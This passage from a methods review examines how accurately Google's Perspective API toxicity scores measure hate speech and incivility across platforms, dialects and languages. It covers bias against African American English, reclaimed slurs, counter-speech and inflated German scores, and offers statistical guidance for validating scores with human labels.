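Ofcom attributes the gap to training on data from the same platforms and users. It does not state which threshold or attribute it used for Perspective, and the threshold probably explains most of the gap. The *Lost in Moderation* audit used the same dataset, presumably with a threshold of 0.5, and found that Perspective flagged 79% of the hateful posts and 42% of the harmless ones. The specialised model flagged slightly fewer of the hateful posts in Ofcom's test.

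About 59% of the audit's posts were hateful. If the same was true of Ofcom's posts, Perspective's precision and recall on them imply that it flagged only about 5% of the non-hateful ones. Ofcom's threshold must then have been much stricter in effect. Assuming bell-shaped score distributions and the audit's AUC of 0.75, raising the threshold that far would reduce recall from about 78% to 25%. This accounts for roughly 53 points of the 65-point gap in recall between the two classifiers. The rest could be due to using a different attribute or treating the posts that HateXplain labels "offensive" differently.

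The specialised model still seems better. Under the same assumption about the share of hateful posts, it flagged about 32% of the harmless posts at a recall of 78%, compared with 42% for Perspective in the audit. This advantage is much smaller than the gap between 78% and 13%. Some of it may come from learning how HateXplain's annotators separated hateful posts from harmless ones, since the model's training labels came from the same project as the test labels.

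Ofcom's reported kappa of 0.39 between the two classifiers casts doubt on the comparison because it conflicts with the precision and recall in the table. Those figures imply that Perspective flagged about a sixth as many posts as the specialised model, and two classifiers whose flag counts differ that much cannot have a kappa above 0.28. Ofcom may have calculated the kappa with another threshold or another set of categories.

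Ofcom also found that accuracy depended on the target. Perspective separated hateful from normal posts less well for Hispanic people than for refugees. A summary on the regulator's website, Ofcom's *How accurate are online hate speech detection tools?* (2024), describes it as "no better than random guessing" for certain ethnic groups. The measure was AUC, but some researchers calculate AUC from yes-or-no flags instead of scores, and it then equals

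(recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2.

With a recall of 13% and a false positive rate of 5%, the result is 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, however good the ranking is. Ofcom does not specify which version of Perspective it used, so its group results justify little more than testing a new dataset by target group. Ofcom says the test does not show that Perspective is a poor classifier in general.

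### Incivility in politics

Political scientists have often used toxicity scores to measure incivility. The Los Angeles Times' *The mean tweets are coming from inside the House* (2022) describes a study that scored the toxicity of 1.3 million tweets from official congressional accounts from 0 to 100 and found that incivility rose by 23% between 2009 and 2019.

Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, tested Perspective on congressional tweets and found that its F1 against human codes for incivility never exceeded 0.33. An F1 of 0.33 means about four errors (false alarms and misses together) for every correct flag, so Perspective would be a bad way to decide which tweets in such a collection are uncivil.

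The result is less informative about how well the scores rank the tweets. A scorer that flags everything has an F1 of 2*b* / (1 + *b*), where *b* is the share of tweets that are uncivil. Since no threshold did better than 0.33, at most about 20% of the tweets can have been uncivil. If the share was close to 20%, Perspective did no better than flagging everything, which would be a complete failure. Again assuming bell-shaped distributions, the same F1 would fit an AUC of about 0.75 if the share was 10%, and about 0.89 if it was 2%, which would be a decent ranking of something so rare.

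The reported rise in incivility could be real even if F1 is low. A trend in average scores can be right when many individual scores are wrong, as long as the errors stay the same over time. The errors in scoring Congress's tweets may have changed, because the subjects that politicians tweet about changed considerably over those ten years. Human coding of a few hundred tweets from the first and last years would test the trend better than any single F1.

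Television news is even further from Perspective's training material. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, compared the scores with human ratings of civility and judged toxicity models inadequate for measuring incivility in news. VentureBeat's *AI displays bias and inflexibility in civility detection, study finds* (2021) reports that the study used 51 broadcast transcripts and a ten-point scale, and that Perspective was insensitive to the lower levels of incivility. A presenter can be condescending or dismissive without using any word that would stand out in a comment section.

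Perspective's accuracy can also vary within one platform, depending on whom the posts address. Nakka (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender*, examined a million tweets directed at state legislators in all 50 US states in January 2021. Perspective predicted toxicity towards men better than toxicity towards women, and its accuracy also varied by race, without a simple pattern. A study of whether female legislators receive more abuse than male ones will therefore understate the difference if Perspective misses more of the abuse aimed at women, and overstate it if Perspective wrongly flags more of the tweets sent to them. The size of the accuracy gap may not be typical, because the tweets come from the month of the attack on the Capitol.

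### A new platform or a different concept

Low accuracy on congressional tweets or broadcast transcripts could mean that Perspective measures toxicity poorly in this kind of text. It could also mean that Perspective measures toxicity correctly but the annotators were labelling something else. Training on text from the same source, or sometimes just changing the threshold, can help with the first problem. If the scorer measures something other than what the annotators labelled, it has to be replaced or used for a less demanding task.

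Researchers can test whether low accuracy comes from a difference in definitions or from the platform's text by having two groups of annotators label the same posts. One group applies Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and the other applies the study's definition of hate speech or incivility. If the scores match the toxicity labels but not the others, Perspective is measuring a different concept from the one the study needs. If the scores match neither set, and the annotators within each group agree reasonably well, Perspective probably doesn't work well on that platform's text.

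Reading the errors also helps show whether Perspective is measuring a different concept from the study or misinterpreting the text. In a study of hate speech, a false alarm on "this referee is a moron" reflects a difference in concept, because the comment is rude but attacks no protected group. If Perspective flags a friendly greeting that contains local slang, it is misinterpreting the text.

By this standard, the evidence that a new platform alone makes the scores inaccurate is fairly weak. The three-platform study, Saveski and colleagues' Twitter validation and the survey of 17,280 people all compared the scores with human judgments of toxicity on social media, and in each the two rose together. The worst political results come from studies of incivility, so the concept being measured is a more likely explanation for the failures in politics than the platform, though nobody seems to have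 labelled the congressional tweets for both toxicity and incivility. Errors from either source are a problem for hate speech researchers, who need the scores to match hate speech labels.

### How to test a new platform

Ofcom found that none of the safety-measure studies it reviewed had checked an off-the-shelf classifier on their own data. It advises researchers to have people label a small sample and to report precision, recall and F1. A check of 100 random items, like the one on TikTok transcripts, can be enough when the scores are used to measure toxicity, but is too small for measuring hate speech where it is rare.

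About 1,200 labels are a reasonable start for a platform where hate speech makes up a few per cent of posts. The researcher scores a large random sample and counts the posts in each score band, then randomly picks posts to label from every band, including the lowest. Here is an invented result for 100,000 posts and a threshold of 0.7.

| Score | Posts | Labelled | Hateful among those labelled | Estimated hateful posts |
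|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 70,000 | 500 | 1 | 140 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 20,000 | 300 | 6 | 400 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 8,000 | 200 | 20 | 800 |
| 0.7 and above | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |

Precision is 50%, give or take seven percentage points. Recall is 1,000 out of 2,340, or 43%, with a plausible range of about 30% to 55%. Most of the uncertainty in recall comes from the three lower bands, so extra labels would help most there. A threshold chosen from these labels would need to be tested on a separate sample.

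The 2,000 flags come close to the estimated total of 2,340 hateful posts only because 1,000 false alarms nearly offset 1,340 misses.

Comparing groups requires more labels. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% precision for one group and 70% for another, annotators must label about 290 flagged posts about each group. To compare recall, they must also label low-scoring posts about both groups.

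The researcher should decide before labelling which results would rule out the scores:

- If the share of hateful posts does not rise clearly from the lowest band to the highest, the scores are useless for finding hate speech on that platform, and no threshold will rescue them.
- If F1 is below about 0.67, wrong decisions outnumber correct flags, and the flags should not stand in for human labels. The example above fails this test with an F1 of 0.46, though its scores would still be a good way to find posts for people to read.
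- If precision or recall differs between the groups or periods in the study by as much as the effect the study hopes to find, the raw scores cannot support the comparison.
- If annotators cannot agree on the labels, the test has no result yet. The definition needs work before anyone blames the scorer.

The 0.67 figure is a convention. Researchers who will accuse named users of hate speech need far higher precision, while those who need only a rough ranking of forums may manage with less. Moderation rules and slang change over time, so a long study should repeat the test on posts from its first and last months.

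## How wording, dialect and language change the score

Perspective's scores depend much more on the words in a text than on why the writer used them. A slur tends to raise the score whether the writer is insulting someone, joking with friends or describing an insult. A hateful claim in polite words tends to score low, which is why Perspective missed most of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen and SBIC.

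These errors do more damage than random noise because they are concentrated in particular groups, dialects and languages. A study that compares groups can find a difference that comes from the scorer. Jigsaw updated its models repeatedly, so each result below applies only to the version tested.

### Identity words in harmless sentences

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw explained why early toxicity models gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In their Wikipedia training data, the word "gay" appeared in about 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of all comments were toxic, so roughly 60% of those containing "gay" were toxic, and the model learned to associate the word itself with toxicity.

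Researchers measured how identity terms affect a model's error rates by putting different terms into the same short sentences and comparing the results. They then retrained the model with the extra harmless Wikipedia text that Jigsaw also used for Perspective. This reduced the gaps between terms but did not eliminate them, and it did not lower the AUC.

The fix seems to have lasted, since neutral mentions of a group caused few of Perspective's false alarms in the 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues. But such mentions would also make up a small share of the false alarms if Perspective made more false alarms of other kinds.

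### African American English

Sap and colleagues reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that Perspective gave higher scores to African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95. In the dialect, the second sentence can mean the same as the first.

The likely cause is the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect may mistake an ordinary expression for abuse, and the model learns to do the same. When Sap and colleagues told some annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English, those annotators were less likely to call it offensive than others who read the same tweet without being told. Models the researchers trained on two popular Twitter datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive.

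The evidence about what causes the gap is indirect for Perspective, because Jigsaw's raters labelled different comments under different instructions. The scores also date from 2019. Researchers comparing Black and white users therefore need to run a new test on the version of Perspective they used, and shouldn't just subtract the 2019 gap.

### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them by using it with pride or affection. Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021) examined this using Perspective scores from about 2019 for tweets by contestants on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race*. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) summarises the result as drag queens scoring higher than white nationalists.

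Some drag queens' accounts had higher average Toxicity scores than every white nationalist's account, and others had lower scores than all of them. The averages ran from about 0.17 to 0.38 for the drag queens and from about 0.21 to 0.29 for the white nationalists. The comparison doesn't measure errors, since drag queens may swear a lot and white nationalists often write politely, but it does show that an account's average Toxicity score is a bad measure of how hateful the account is.

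In a more controlled test, Dorn and colleagues took 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and put eight slurs in turn where each tweet's original slur had been. Six gender-queer annotators then judged whether each version would be harmful from a member of the group in question and from an outsider. They found 15.5% harmful from a member and 82.4% harmful from an outsider.

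For 464 of the texts, the wording made it clear that the author belonged to the group. Perspective's precision on these was only 0.08, and its recall was 0.47. The precision is low mainly because so few of the texts were harmful. There were apparently just 15, since every model's recall is a multiple of one fifteenth. Perspective would then have flagged 7 of those and about 80 of the 449 harmless texts, a false positive rate of roughly 18%. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5 flagged more than half of the harmless texts.

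Even 18% is probably an overestimate for ordinary posts by gender-queer users. Dorn and colleagues started from tweets that another toxicity classifier, Detoxify, had rated highly toxic, which made false alarms more likely.

When the annotators imagined an outsider as the author, Perspective instead missed most of the harmful texts. Its precision of 0.80 and F1 of 0.41 imply a recall of only about 28%. Perspective scores only the text, so it gives the same score whoever wrote it and can't be right in both cases.

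Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, compared Identity Attack scores with the views of people from the targeted groups. They recruited Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators between October 2024 and April 2025 and collected 100 posts for each of three slurs. The annotators said whether they would want each post reported as hate speech, once assuming its author belonged to the group and once assuming the author did not. The table gives the average distance between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported.

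| Slur against | Author belongs to the group | Author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Gay people | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Women | 0.18 | 0.22 |

No post with the slur against Black people scored below 0.40, so Perspective in effect treated the posts' authors as outsiders. Its distance of 0.14 from the annotators in that column is about as small as it could be, because six people judged each post and even a perfect score would differ from their share by 0.1 to 0.16 on average. But this small distance doesn't show that Perspective could tell the worse posts from the milder ones, since the annotators didn't agree on which those were (their alpha on that question was −0.06).

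*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used the same 300 posts to test whether Perspective and eight newer systems could separate reclaimed from derogatory uses. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.7 on Identity Attack, was among the weakest by F1. None of the systems did well, and kappa with the majority label was at most 0.30 over the three slurs together. Part of the reason is that the annotators agreed little with each other. With both kinds of reclaimed use counted as one, their alpha was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.10 for the one against gay people and −0.03 for the one against Black people. The majority label for that last slur is close to arbitrary, so a low kappa with it is little evidence of how well any system scores.

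### Friendly swearing

A swear word can give even a compliment a high Toxicity score, as Kumar and colleagues saw in their survey of comments from 2019 and 2020. Swearing is common in abusive comments, so the model learns to associate it with toxicity, much as it did with "gay". But here Jigsaw could not solve the problem by training the model to ignore swear words, because people do find many comments that contain them toxic.

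Jigsaw instead offered another attribute, Severe Toxicity. Its full definition, which Mihaljević and Steffen (2023) reproduce in *How toxic is antisemitism?*, says the attribute is much less sensitive to mild cases, including positive uses of curse words. Identity Attack is usually the better choice for hate speech, since a friendly swear word doesn't attack anyone's identity.

### HateCheck

Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck in 2021 to find out which kinds of text cause errors in hate speech classifiers. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers find machine learning models still struggle to detect hate speech*, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed people at 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. They used this work to develop 29 tests, 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless sentences that resemble them.

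Many of the sentences come from templates. "I hate [group]", for example, gives one sentence each for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators labelled every sentence. If fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label, Röttger and colleagues dropped the sentence and all the others from its template. This left 3,728 sentences, of which 2,563 were hateful.

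In a December 2020 test, a sentence counted as flagged if Perspective gave it an Identity Attack score above 0.5. Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful sentences but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 76.6%, while flagging every sentence would have given 69%.

Perspective got more than 95% correct on 11 of the 18 tests of hateful sentences. It did worst on four kinds of harmless sentence. The examples here are invented.

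| Harmless sentence | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Denies a hateful statement | "No immigrant deserves to be hurt." | 3.8% |
| Condemns hate and quotes it | "Anyone who says 'I hate immigrants' should be ashamed." | 15.6% |
| Condemns hate without quoting it | "Hating immigrants is shameful." | 18.4% |
| Uses a reclaimed slur | A gay man proudly calls himself by an anti-gay slur. | 28.4% |

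Perspective got about three quarters of the remaining harmless sentences right, including neutral remarks about a group and swearing that attacks nobody. The pattern fits a model that adds up hostile words and group names. "No immigrant deserves to be hurt" contains nearly the same words as a threat, and the "no" lowers the score too little.

HateCheck uses harmless sentences that classifiers were expected to get wrong, and ordinary harmless posts seldom look like that, so its error rates are not estimates for real posts. Failing a test reveals a real weakness, but passing one is weaker evidence of accuracy because the sentences are short and clear. The results also depend on the threshold of 0.5, since Perspective could have scored most quotations lower than most open hatred and still have flagged both. Altered spelling can lower Perspective's scores too.

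In *HateDay*, later versions of Perspective ranked constructed English sentences well, with an average precision of 95.1%, but that single figure doesn't show whether they still failed on denials and quotations. A newer suite, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), has similar tests in ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

### Counter-speech

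People who oppose hate speech often have to repeat some of it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether classifiers can distinguish hateful statements from expert-written replies to them. One statement calls Jews greedy by birth, and its reply repeats the claim to trace it to medieval stereotypes.

| Attribute | Counter-speech wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
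|---|---|---|
| Insult | 4.4% ± 3.9 | 61.1% ± 9.9 |
| Toxicity | 20.0% ± 7.5 | 36.7% ± 9.2 |
| Identity Attack | 21.1% ± 7.5 | 33.3% ± 9.7 |

The percentages are all multiples of one ninetieth, so the test probably had 90 statements of each kind. Toxicity and Identity Attack performed about equally, which suggests that choosing the attribute closest to hate speech does little to keep counter-speech from being flagged. Insult flagged few replies, but it also missed most of the hate speech.

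Perspective flagged about a fifth of the expert counter-speech replies, compared with more than four fifths of the counter-speech in HateCheck three years earlier. The texts are too different for this to show that the model improved. HateCheck's sentences are short and repeat the hateful idea directly. The expert replies are often longer, and apparently only 7 of the 90 contained quotation marks. The stretch of text that a reply shared with the statement it answered averaged 3.4 words.

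On the same texts, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies and missed 20% of the hateful statements. When Gligorić and colleagues explained to GPT-4 the difference between using and mentioning hateful language, gave it examples and had it reason step by step, it wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the replies but missed slightly more hate. Nearly all the replies could therefore be classified correctly from their text alone. Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify because whether they are hateful often depends on who wrote them.

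Perspective also misclassified counter-speech in German. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) tested Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service on a dataset designed to be difficult for classifiers. Both services misclassified the same 315 texts, many of which were counter-speech or reports of hate crimes. A study that used such scores to measure how a community responds to an attack could easily count the community's protests as more hate.

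### Antisemitism in German posts

Mihaljević and Steffen examined both hate that the API missed and criticism that it flagged in 3,642 German posts from the COVID-19 pandemic. About 3,200 came from Telegram and 400 from Twitter. Nine researchers labelled the posts, usually with one person per post. Their agreement on a separate sample of 445 posts reached a kappa of 0.84. They marked 679 posts as expressing or discussing antisemitism.

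Perspective gave the 679 antisemitic posts a median Identity Attack score of 0.70, compared with 0.33 for the rest. The median was highest for open antisemitism, at 0.83. It was 0.63 for posts that compared pandemic rules with the persecution of Jews, and 0.53 for coded antisemitism, which, for example, blames a secret elite without mentioning Jews.

The training labels may explain part of this difference, because a model can't learn to recognise an antisemitic code from the ratings of people who don't recognise it. Mihaljević and Steffen found a comment in Jigsaw's public data that combined an image of occultist bloodsuckers with a claim about Zionists wanting a world war. The 54 crowd workers who rated it gave it an average toxicity of only 0.33.

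Scores also depended on the attribute. Of 89 posts that endorsed antisemitism and referred to Jews openly, 85 scored above 0.5 on Identity Attack, 69 on Toxicity and 60 on Severe Toxicity. The paper warns that a threshold of 0.5 would miss more than half of the posts with coded antisemitism or Holocaust comparisons. That can't be true of Identity Attack, because its median score was above 0.5 for both kinds of post, so the warning must be about other attributes.

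The API's worst failure was on posts that criticised antisemitism. They had higher median scores than posts that endorsed it on every attribute except Threat. On Identity Attack, a sentence that flatly denied the Holocaust scored 0.07, while one about the Holocaust's unique contempt for humanity scored 0.93.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the author's stance. By the published shares, roughly nine in ten of the critical posts came from Twitter, while nearly all the antisemitic Telegram posts endorsed antisemitism. Mihaljević and Steffen had found the tweets by searching for words related to antisemitism, so the critical posts probably contained more words like "Jews" and "Nazis", which could raise the scores whatever the author's stance. The pair of sentences is also evidence that wording affects the score, since the one that scored high contains stronger language. Perspective's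 scores still could not separate posts endorsing antisemitism from posts criticizing it in this collection, at any threshold.

### Inflated scores in German

The figures for German posts also need care because Nogara and colleagues found that German text in general got higher Toxicity scores than text in other languages. They used several comparisons to rule out the possibility that Germans, Austrians and Swiss just write more toxic tweets.

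Researchers machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English, and the median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Because machine translation might soften insults, they used Italian tweets as a control. In random samples of 10,000 tweets per language, translation into English made a median difference of 0.085 for German and almost none for Italian. Translating Italian tweets into German had an effect similar to that in the first test. Softer wording is an unlikely explanation for this, because the tweets were originally Italian.

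Summaries of random Wikipedia articles also scored higher in German than in English. Encyclopedia articles are rarely toxic in any language, so cultural differences are unlikely to explain the gap. Arabic, Chinese and Japanese summaries did not show the same irregularities.

The scores for tweets from German-speaking countries had unusual spikes, with more than 10% of them matching one of ten values to eight decimal places. Nogara and colleagues checked whether letters such as "ä" and "ü" were responsible, but German tweets without them had the same spikes and Swedish tweets with similar letters did not. They couldn't trace the spikes to particular words either. The cause is probably in the model, which outsiders can't inspect.

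A moderation system that flagged tweets as toxic at a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged about ten times more tweets in German than in their English translations. Across thresholds, the median increase was 430%, or more than five times as many flagged tweets.

They also report that the gap between the German and English scores grew with the German score, with a correlation of 0.9. This adds little because most English scores were close to zero, so the gap was nearly equal to the German score and a strong correlation was almost inevitable.

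The study shows that German scores were too high when Nogara and colleagues scored their random tweets in September 2022, and when they scored the vaccine tweets and the Wikipedia texts between September and December 2023. It had no human labels, so it doesn't show how well Perspective ranked German texts, since a scorer can score every text too high and still put the most toxic ones at the top. The ranking can't have been very poor, though, because Nogara and colleagues cite a study of German Telegram posts in which Perspective's F1 was 53.5%, compared with 54.8% for a purpose-built classifier.

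Weber and colleagues' results on German newspaper comments show that inflated scores don't keep Perspective from missing comments it should flag. A researcher therefore can't correct German scores by subtracting a constant or using a threshold set for English. Comparing average scores in Germany and France would be worthless without labels in both languages.

### Portuguese and Hindi

In *A Change in Perspective*, Buzelin, Aquino and colleagues tested Perspective's Toxicity score in June 2024 on Portuguese and English tweets. They gave both test sets the same proportion of toxic tweets, 21%, and chose the threshold with the best F1 for each language.

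| | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Precision | 81% | 48% |
| Recall | 74% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 78% |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Perspective performed poorly in Portuguese. Flagging nothing would have been 79% accurate, slightly better than Perspective. A language model that Buzelin and colleagues trained on only 100 labelled Portuguese tweets also had a better AUC.

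But the comparison with English is unfair. The English tweets came from the Davidson dataset, and Buzelin and colleagues counted 21,720 of its 25,000 tweets as toxic. Only 5.8% of that dataset is hate speech, so nearly all of the toxic tweets must have been merely offensive. Perspective therefore had to find hate speech in Portuguese but only had to separate rude tweets from polite ones in English, which is what Jigsaw designed it for. Its AUC on English hate speech was also about 0.74 to 0.75 in SBIC and HateXplain, so the Portuguese result is roughly what one might expect in English on a comparable task.

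The small number of tweets needed to train a model that beats Perspective fits this explanation, because a model trained on the dataset's own labels learns the dataset's definition of hate speech as well as the language. Perspective may still score Portuguese less accurately than English, but a study would need to use the same annotation rules in both languages to measure the difference.

*Leveraging Multilingual Transformers for Hate Speech Detection* (Ghosh Roy, Narayan and colleagues, 2021) used Perspective's scores for English and German tweets but not for Hindi ones, because Perspective did not yet support Hindi in Devanagari, the usual script. Perspective had added that support by December 2021, and *HateCheckHIn* (2022) tested it on constructed Hindi sentences, with a threshold of 0.5 on Toxicity. Perspective was more accurate than the two other models in the test, on both hateful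 and harmless sentences.

Jigsaw launched its multilingual model that same month, so the Hindi test may have used the model in its first weeks. Outperforming two other models is also weak evidence of accuracy. The later study of 20 million Hindi posts used a threshold of only 0.2, which suggests that Hindi scores ran low, unlike the German scores, which ran high. *HateDay* found the worst results in non-European languages, so a claim that a model supports a language shouldn't be taken as evidence that it is accurate in that language.

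### Testing for these effects

The most direct test uses matched pairs, two texts that differ only in the feature of interest. A researcher worried about dialect could take 200 harmless tweets in standard English and have speakers of African American English rewrite them. Other speakers would need to confirm that the two texts in each pair mean the same thing and are equally harmless. Rewriting can easily change something else that may affect the score, such as formality. Nogara and colleagues cite a study in which changing a sentence from active to passive, or reordering its words, changed Perspective's score significantly. A control group of rewrites within standard English would show how much scores tend to change from rewording alone.

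The researcher scores both versions on the same day, with the same attribute. It is best to specify the language in the request, because automatic detection could mistake a dialect for another language. For each pair, the researcher subtracts one score from the other and averages the differences. With *n* pairs and a standard deviation *s* of the differences, the 95% interval is

mean difference ± 1.96 × *s* / √*n*.

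If the dialect version scores 0.08 higher on average and *s* is 0.20, the interval for 200 pairs is 0.05 to 0.11. A small average can hide a large effect at the threshold, so the flags need a separate count. Suppose Perspective flags only the dialect version in 24 pairs and only the standard version in 4. The dialect then adds 20 flags per 200 tweets, or 10 percentage points. If *b* and *c* are the two counts, the interval around this figure is

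(*b* − *c*) / *n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*,

which gives 5 to 15 points.

Sentences made from the same template are not independent, so eight versions of one tweet provide much less information than eight separate tweets. Dorn and colleagues made hundreds of texts from 109 templates. The simplest solution is to average the results within each template and use the number of templates as the sample size.

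Matched pairs show how a feature changes the score, but not how often it causes errors in real posts. To measure that, researchers can label real posts and calculate separate error rates for counter-speech, friendly swearing, reclaimed slurs and everything else, for example. Annotators should record the style of each post without seeing its score.

Many of these groups will be small, and the usual "plus or minus" interval fails when errors are few. If Perspective flags none of 20 harmless posts, that formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval works better. For an error rate *p* in *n* posts, with *z* = 1.96, it is

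(*p* + *z*² / 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*² / *n*).

| False alarms | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 6% to 17% |
| 40 of 400 | 10% | 7% to 13% |

A test of 20 posts can reveal a failure as bad as Perspective's on the quotations in HateCheck, but it can't show that Perspective scores a group of posts reliably. Comparing two groups requires even more posts. If Perspective wrongly flags 10 of 100 harmless posts in standard English and 20 of 100 in dialect, the true gap could be between about zero and 20 percentage points.

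The write-up should give the date of scoring, the attribute, the language setting and the threshold. A team that scores data over several years should also score the same fixed set of texts from each style in every round. If their scores jump between rounds, the model has changed, and that change may also explain an apparent trend in hate speech.

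## Using scores to check human labels

Perspective's scores can help check a set of human labels, but they can't show whether a particular label is right. If hateful posts score higher on average than harmless ones, the labels probably measure something real. A post whose label and score conflict is worth labelling again. Replacing the label with one based on the score usually makes a dataset worse, because the annotators are right in most of these cases.

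### The case for using scores

Human labelling is slow and expensive. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The researchers paid about 10,000 American crowd workers $7 each to rate 20 new comments and six reference comments. With four ratings per comment, this comes to $1.40 a comment, or about $70,000 in total. Labelling every comment a second time would double that cost, while Perspective is free.

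Perspective also gives the same text the same score every time unless Jigsaw changes the model. People are less consistent. Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, had members of their team label the same posts twice. Those who gave each post a single label repeated 91% of their earlier labels on average.

Scores also come from outside the annotation team, which matters when a few people label much of a dataset. Arhin and colleagues found that one annotator had helped label 5,730 HateXplain posts, about 28% of the total. If that person had misread the instructions, comparing their labels with the scores might reveal it, because the posts they called hateful would score unusually low or the ones they called harmless would score unusually high.

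### Labels and scores that rise together

Comparing scores and labels across a whole dataset is a good way to catch gross failures. If workers had clicked at random, or someone had attached the labels to the wrong rows, posts labeled hateful and posts labeled harmless would have about the same average score. If someone had swapped the codes for the two labels, the posts labeled hateful would have the lower average score.

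*Statistical Analysis of Perspective Scores on Hate Speech Detection* (2021) uses analysis of variance (ANOVA) to test whether average scores differ between label categories by more than chance would explain. The aim was to find scores that help detect hate speech, but the same test can check labels. A significant result shows only that scores and labels are related. In a dataset of many thousands of posts, even a tiny difference can be significant, so the size of the difference is more informative.

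Kennedy and colleagues compared Perspective with a finer measure than a yes-or-no label. Their workers answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it insulted or dehumanised a group or called for violence. A statistical model then combined the answers into a single hate score:

log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ.

The left side compares the probability of answer *k* with that of the next milder answer. *θ* is the comment's hate score, *δ* is how hateful a comment must be to get high answers on the question, *α* is how reluctant the worker is to give high answers, and *τ*ₖ is the difficulty of moving from the next milder answer to *k*. The model estimates *α* for each worker, so a comment's score doesn't depend on whether strict or lenient workers rated it.

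Perspective's Toxicity score correlated with this hate score at 0.66, and its Identity Attack score at 0.42. The best model that Kennedy and colleagues trained on the corpus reached 0.84. They treated Perspective as a benchmark to beat and did not use it to validate their labels. Still, the 0.66 correlation is decent evidence that the workers' labels and Perspective's scores reflect related qualities in the comments.

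The correlation would probably be lower for ordinary comments. Kennedy and colleagues deliberately selected many comments that a model predicted to be hateful or supportive and fewer from the middle, and such a wide spread tends to raise correlations. The selection was also not fully independent of Perspective, because Identity Attack scores helped choose the pilot comments used to train the selection model. Jigsaw also helped fund the project.

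The low figure for Identity Attack is surprising, since its definition is closer to hate speech than Toxicity's. One likely reason is that the hate score also measures respect and support. A friendly comment from a bisexual person scored −2.99 and a neutral one about a job scored −0.50, but neither is an identity attack, so an accurate Identity Attack score would be near zero for both. A researcher who checked the labels only against Identity Attack might have doubted them without good reason. Other checks in the same study supported the labels. The hate score had an estimated reliability of 0.94 out of 1, and reference comments chosen to represent more hateful levels got higher average scores, although some neighbouring levels hardly differed.

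It can also be hard to tell why scores and labels don't match. Fewer comments from Twitter than from YouTube or Reddit had high hate scores. Kennedy and colleagues suggested that they might have selected too few hateful tweets, Twitter might have already filtered some out, Perspective might have been less accurate on Twitter, or workers might have interpreted tweets differently. Only the last explanation would be a problem with the labels.

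*Rating the Raters* (2026) tests language models against the corpus's human ratings, including those for 70 reference comments with more than 200 annotations each.

Human labels can closely match the scores and still be wrong. In the Davidson dataset, 77.4% of tweets are offensive but not hateful. Suppose careless annotators labeled all of these tweets hateful and the rest correctly. A perfect toxicity detector would agree with all of their labels, but with only 22.6% of the correct ones. A researcher who used that detector to choose between these annotators and an accurate team would choose the careless ones.

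### The labels that matched Perspective best

Arhin and colleagues similarly used Perspective to validate new labels. They relabelled 100 posts from each of HateXplain, SBIC and Jigsaw's public data. They used Perspective and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity scorer, as "external annotators".

The researchers gave each post three labels. For the strict label, they looked only for certain words and ignored what the post meant. For the relaxed label, they considered whether the context changed the answer. For the in-group label, they asked whether the post would still be offensive if a member of the group it mentioned had written it. The table shows how often each set of labels agreed with Perspective at a threshold of 0.5.

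| Labels | HateXplain | SBIC | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 60% | 96% |
| Strict | 75% | 75% | 91% |
| Relaxed | 68% | 58% | 92% |
| In-group | 66% | 58% | 92% |

On HateXplain and SBIC, Perspective agreed most with the strict labels, which followed a word-based rule and ignored meaning. Such a rule is a poor way to label SBIC posts, which often imply a stereotype without using an offensive word. The strict labels matched the original ones on 54 of the 100 SBIC posts, while the relaxed labels matched them on 86. On the 46 posts where the strict and original labels differed, Perspective appears from the figures to have matched the strict label about 30 times.

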